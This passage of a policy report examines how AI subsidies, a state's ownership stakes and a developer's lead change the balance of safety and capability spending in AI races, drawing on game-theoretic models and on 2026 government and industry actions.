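| Half price for safety compute only | 12.4% | 0.04 |

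The narrower subsidy lowers the risk and costs about half as much. Developers use 80% more compute for safety, but they also use 24% more for performance, since safer systems make racing less dangerous.

Gan finds a similar response in the model of three racing developers. If every developer must use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. But developers also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, by taking compute away from customers. If they also followed a common rule on research speed, the probability would be 4.1%. These figures come from an assumed scenario with a very high starting risk, but they suggest that a safety subsidy loses much of its effect if developers remain free to speed up their research.

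The timing of a subsidy also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that extra safety research should usually come early, because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. A subsidy that grows in step with a developer's total compute, however, would put most of the money at the end.

For less extreme harms, businesses that use AI models also have a reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The firms lose money when the chatbot makes a harmful mistake. The provider's safety training benefits all of them, but the provider cannot recover the full value through its fees, so it may invest too little.

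Tsoy finds that subsidising the firms that use a provider's model raises total safety if they train the model further themselves. If they leave all the work to the provider, the subsidy should go to the provider. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but cost public money. Audits and fines don't need this funding, but they lower profits and could slow adoption. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks, so it supports subsidies more for preventing everyday mistakes than for preventing disasters.

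### Checking what the money bought

Officials, like rivals, can see a data centre more easily than they can see how its owner uses it. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan points out that distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder. Some work is both, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably.

A developer that could buy compute for safety work at half price would have a reason to label as much of its work as possible "safety". It could also use the discount on safety work it had already planned and spend the savings on performance. A government could require total safety spending to rise, but it would need to know what the developer would have spent without the subsidy.

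Developers may not keep their promises to devote compute to safety research, and OpenAI reportedly did not. In 2023 the company pledged that, over four years, it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share.

Paying for results avoids some of these problems. The developer would receive money only if outside experts accepted its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments help fund auditors and evaluators, and that they use safety cases to judge compliance only if the regulator has the expertise to review them. Funding evaluators has another advantage in the race model, because it does not make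 any developer's compute cheaper.

A government could base some of a subsidy's conditions on promises developers have already made. Many have published "if-then" commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as responses that take effect when a model reaches a set level of capability. The government could withhold a payment if a model reached that level and its developer did not respond as promised. But the developer usually chooses the level and runs the first test, so the payment would give it a reason to set the level high or test less thoroughly.

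### Conditions in the programmes of 2026

Governments already attach conditions to AI support, but mostly for purposes other than safety. South Korea's performance target, for example, gives its subsidised teams a reason to move compute from safety to performance.

In the United States, the main safety measures of 2026 are voluntary and separate from the subsidies. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the request is for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The framework behind the order was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. If the terms stay secret, outsiders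 cannot tell whether a developer has met them.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models internally, have a separate team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties, puts no limit on the speed of development and does not require companies to publish the audits. Governments could still make these four measures conditions for subsidies, and auditors could confirm that the measures exist more easily than they could measure safety research.

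The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, lists AI standards, evaluation tools and support for research among its purposes. Such evaluation tools would make conditional subsidies easier to run, even if the bill itself did not create any such subsidies.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's suggestion of an American-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This reward would not need a budget, and access to strong models or scarce chips might persuade a follower more than cash would. That access would also help the follower catch up, and the United States would have to trust the follower to keep to the rules afterwards.

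### The state as shareholder and regulator

Shares give a government another way to set conditions. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes terms the US government has already obtained from other companies. If Intel loses majority control of its chip factories, the government may buy another 5% of the company. The government also has a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of a model that had failed its safety tests.

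The difficulty is that the government would own part of a company it was regulating. Officials were already restricting OpenAI's releases when its offer of a 5% stake became public. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI made the offer while trying to ease political pressure.

If a safety delay lowered OpenAI's value by 2%, or about $17 billion at its March valuation, a 5% public stake would lose about $0.85 billion. Since the stake leaves the national payoff unchanged, a government that cared only about that payoff would have no new reason to object to the delay. A conflict arises if officials care more about the public fund than about private shareholders, for instance because the fund pays dividends to voters.

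Even without shares, the government has a financial interest in developers. It takes 21% of a profitable company's income in corporate tax, and a 5% stake would add a claim on about another 4%. The stake is more troubling politically than its small size would imply, because everyone can watch its price fall on the day a regulator delays a product. If the government held shares in only some developers, it would also have a reason to treat their competitors more harshly. Altman's proposal for equal stakes in all the leading American developers would reduce that incentive among those companies, but not towards newcomers or foreign companies.

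An owner can also press a developer to be less careful. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when asked about such investments, and that he had rejected calls to slow development, citing competition with China. The government took no board seat at Intel, so a stake on the same terms would give it little formal control over safety, though it would have other ways to apply pressure.

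Public money can come with conditions that weaken a developer's own safety rules, even when the government is only a customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as a question of who sets the limits once the state depends on a private model.

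China's government is already both an investor in AI developers and their regulator. State funds own shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot, while officials register AI models, review companies' security and influence who gets compute. The Cairo Review argues that with such tools, Beijing has little need to take over its developers outright. Officials could use them to support strict safety conditions, but could just as easily use them to help a developer catch up faster.

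Separating the government's roles as shareholder and regulator would reduce the conflict. An independent fund could hold shares without voting rights, and a different agency could decide on releases and publish its reasons. But without votes, the fund could not block a dangerous release, and that power is the main attraction of a golden share. The government would have to rely on its regulator to block one, which it could do without owning any shares.

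## Does a longer lead buy more caution?

A longer lead can make the leading developer more careful, because that developer can slow down and still win. But it can also push a trailing developer to take bigger risks, or make the leader less willing to wait for its rival. The outcome depends mostly on how much the developers mind losing to each other and how dangerous they think the race is. A subsidy to the leader is therefore an unreliable way to increase caution.

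### A leader that spends its lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest argument for a longer lead. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage.

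A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the win is safe, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then gets about s − Δ on average, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is greater than 1) and wins.

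At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.6 gives 60%. Cutting the enmity to 0.5 raises the chance as much as doubling the lead does.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss subsidies, but their formula can be applied to them. At an enmity of 1, a subsidy that adds 0.1 to the leader's capability makes a safe outcome 10 percentage points more likely. The same subsidy to the laggard makes it 10 points less likely, and equal additions to both have no effect. A subsidy that took the laggard from 0.3 behind to 0.3 ahead would leave the risk unchanged, but one half that size would make the two teams level, and neither would take any precautions.

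The model's assumptions favor caution by the leader, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. The leader therefore has no use for its spare capability except to make its AI safer. A real developer can also use a longer lead to win more customers.

The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. A publicly announced subsidy could have either effect, depending on what it reveals about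 the gap.

### When the laggard gambles

A laggard that expects to lose may take a risk it would avoid if it were level with the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each stage, a state can wait, use a version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. A laggard at the lowest level of knowledge has no well-understood version, so it must either wait or use the most powerful one it can build.

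A simplified calculation shows when it gambles. Suppose losing costs the laggard e and a disaster costs it 1. If it gambles, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the leader wins. Gambling pays if

e × w > (1 − e) × d.

If d is 11%, a laggard with an enmity of 0.3 needs at least a 26% chance of winning to make the gamble worthwhile. With an enmity of 0.6, it needs only about 7%.

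If the laggard catches up, it can use an equally powerful version that it understands better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, this cuts the chance of disaster from 11% per attempt to 1%. They find that a close race is safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the unequal race is safer.

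Stafford and colleagues consider two ways other countries could respond to a laggard that is ready to gamble: helping it catch up, so that it no longer needs to be reckless, or helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating either as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

The size of the subsidy is likely to matter as much as who gets it. A state that is hopelessly behind becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, so giving it a modest subsidy could be worse than giving it none or a large one. Helping both states learn faster has an unclear effect. They would master the technology sooner and could then use it safely, but each would also have more reason to fear that its rival was about to win.

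Spending a lead on safety research can also increase the total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the states avoid the most powerful version while its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20%. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, they use it at every stage of the race, and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements bring the risk back down.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the laggard in a race is more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs, choosing between safe moves of one step and unsafe moves of 1.5 steps. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Being ahead made people more careful if both players had just chosen safely, but the statistical evidence was weak. These patterns were also found only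 after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. If the patterns are real, a lead leads to more caution when the rival is already being careful.

### Racing ahead and then pausing

A leader may also slow down because it expects its rival to do the same later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm moving at full speed. Whenever the best AI is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

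In the cautious pattern, called pacing, the laggard goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may first race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pause until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together as fast as the threshold rises. Racing first makes sense only if the danger grows with the distance above the threshold. If all distances above it are equally dangerous, a leader that is going to pause does best to pause at once.

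If disasters occur at the same rate at any distance above the safety threshold, three quantities determine whether the firms pace or race constantly. They are the rate α at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, the rate β at which that progress lowers its rival's profit, and the fraction g of full speed at which the safety threshold rises.

- Below a disaster rate of (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because each would gain by breaking away from joint pacing.
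- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and constant racing cannot, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

Faster safety progress and greater danger both favour pacing. So does patience, if the danger grows with distance.

With invented values of 1 for α, 0.5 for β and 0.5 for g, the two cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.5 disasters a year, which correspond to a 22% and a 39% chance of disaster within a year. Fudenberg and Koh do not ask how a subsidy would change the leader's behaviour, but the effect can be calculated from their formulas. In the table, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and discounts future profits at 60% a year, because total profits in the model are finite only if the discount rate is high. The lead is measured in months of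 full-speed progress.

| Disasters per year above the threshold | Longest lead at which the leader waits for its rival | Longest time firms can hide new models without ending joint pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | None |
| 0.30 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 0.35 | 7.6 months | 16 months |
| 0.40 | 12.7 months | 27 months |
| 0.50 or more | Any | Any |

In the middle range, a longer lead makes the leader less cautious, the opposite of what happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The leader waits because both firms will be safe once its rival has caught up. If the rival is far behind, the leader has to wait longer for that safety, and its lead shrinks as it waits.

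At 0.35 disasters a year, a leader that would wait with a six-month lead would therefore race if a subsidy extended the lead to nine months. A subsidy to the laggard that cut the lead from nine months to six would make the leader wait. A subsidy that made both developers' capability research 10% faster would raise the cutoffs from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.6, which favours racing. A subsidy that sped up safety research would lower the cutoffs.

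The last column of the table covers secrecy, since a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, joint pacing lasts only if the rival's delay in responding is short enough. They suggest that firms could let outside evaluators track their unreleased models. A government could make this a condition of a subsidy, and the condition might do more to encourage caution than the money itself.

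### Three developers and a common rule

A leader's pause may also be very short compared with the delay a binding rule would impose. In Gan's model, three racing developers take 18 months to climb the capability scale, which ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. If they all had to follow a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the probability would fall to 47%.

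The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that:

- compute doubles every six months
- at full speed, developers use 50% of their compute for capability research and 5% for safety research
- the prize for the commercial winner makes up half of the industry's final value
- income from customers along the way does not affect the developers' choices
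- the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists.

Gan also assumes, rather than measures, how much an early arrival helps a developer win, setting it at the level that makes three developers choose to spend half of their compute on research. The model therefore cannot show that real developers race this hard, only how much a rule would slow them if they did. The 69-month figure also depends on an extreme policy, in which developers use just 0.06% of their compute for capability research and rely on growth in compute for progress.

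Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06% of compute, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule brings.

Gan's model gives no developer a head start, but its formulas can be used to estimate the effect of one. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Extra speed is then worth slightly less to it. By a rough calculation, it would cut capability research from half of its compute to about a third and take 20 or 21 months instead of 18. It would therefore use two or three months of its one-year lead for caution. A subsidy that let its rivals catch up would remove this small gain in caution.

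Subsidising a newcomer could do more harm, because an extra frontier developer may raise the risk of catastrophe even if it never wins. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Subsidising all the developers could also make them race harder. When Gan shortens the full-speed race from 18 months to 12, each developer puts 95% of its compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

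Sharing research has the opposite effect. If every developer published its capability findings at once, none could win the prize by being faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI, so the developer would bear all of the danger it added instead of a third. Developers would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, as Gan notes, they publish late, keep some findings private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. A subsidy that requires recipients to publish their findings should still encourage racing less than one that lets them keep them secret.

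A leader could also trade its knowledge for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the size of the gap between the two determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

### How many developers share the money

The effect of subsidising every developer may depend on how many there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more firms join.

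When there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in the race and hope to win.

In Dziuda's model, more money for every firm always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are few firms, but more dangerous if there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. So a subsidy to a laggard is riskiest when it keeps the firm in a race it would otherwise have left. But if a publicly funded project puts safety first, the model suggests that private firms would become more careful too.

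Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan that one firm's restraint will slow its rivals. In their model, rivals slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach. In Gan's main scenario, rivals barely respond to a small step toward caution and only partly to a large one. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a subsidy that makes one developer's commitment believable could be worth more than one that lengthens its lead.

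### A front-runner that would rather stop

A country that is ahead might prefer a moratorium to winning the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. In the model, racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, which is a catastrophe for both states.

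The formulas show how the size of the lead changes the outcome. The table assumes that the winner takes everything and that the technology is fairly predictable. It represents the lead as the front-runner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Front-runner's chance of winning | Outcome if a catastrophe costs twice what winning is worth | Outcome if it costs five times as much |
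|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 73% | Both race | Both pause |
| 88% | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

If a catastrophe would do less harm, a longer lead rules out a joint pause. A front-runner that is well ahead is willing to pause alone, and the laggard keeps racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If a catastrophe would do more harm, the laggard would rather pause than risk one, as long as the front-runner pauses too. A longer lead then helps, because it makes the front-runner willing to pause first.

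Roussel and colleagues do not apply the model to subsidies. In these examples, a subsidy to the front-runner makes a joint pause more likely only if the laggard fears a catastrophe enough. If it doesn't, a subsidy that lets the laggard catch up makes a joint pause possible, though the two states would still have to trust each other. Subsidizing both equally changes nothing if the gap between them stays the same.

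The perceived severity of a catastrophe therefore matters more than the lead. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived severity is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not how much a government would give up to avoid the danger. Much of it also comes from the United States and Britain, while the laggard whose fear matters most is probably China.

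### What developers have done

Leading developers have been more willing to call for a slower race than to slow down themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. They also note the objection that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. A more charitable explanation, based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, is that a firm under pressure to race can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

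In November 2026 Anthropic went further and announced that it would delay its next training run. Forecasters expected the delay to have little effect, which fits Gan's results. There, even a developer that halves its research share for the whole period arrives only about four months later, because its compute keeps growing. A company that postpones a training run can also use the chips for other research.

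The delay is weak evidence that a long lead makes a developer more cautious, because Anthropic did not have a long lead. OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's that month. Anthropic may have acted out of concern for safety, or in the hope that others would follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead is easier to give up than a large one, but only if the rival then slows down as well.

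The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that each developer would still gain as much as before from going faster. Writing the accord's controls and audits into law would not change this. The audits could make it harder for developers to race in secret, but only if rivals learned what the auditors found in unreleased models.

The companies that signed the accord also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that these meetings may raise competition law concerns. A government could avoid some of these concerns by setting a speed limit itself and making it a condition of public support for every developer. But the limit would bind only developers that wanted the money, and American subsidies could not bind Chinese developers.
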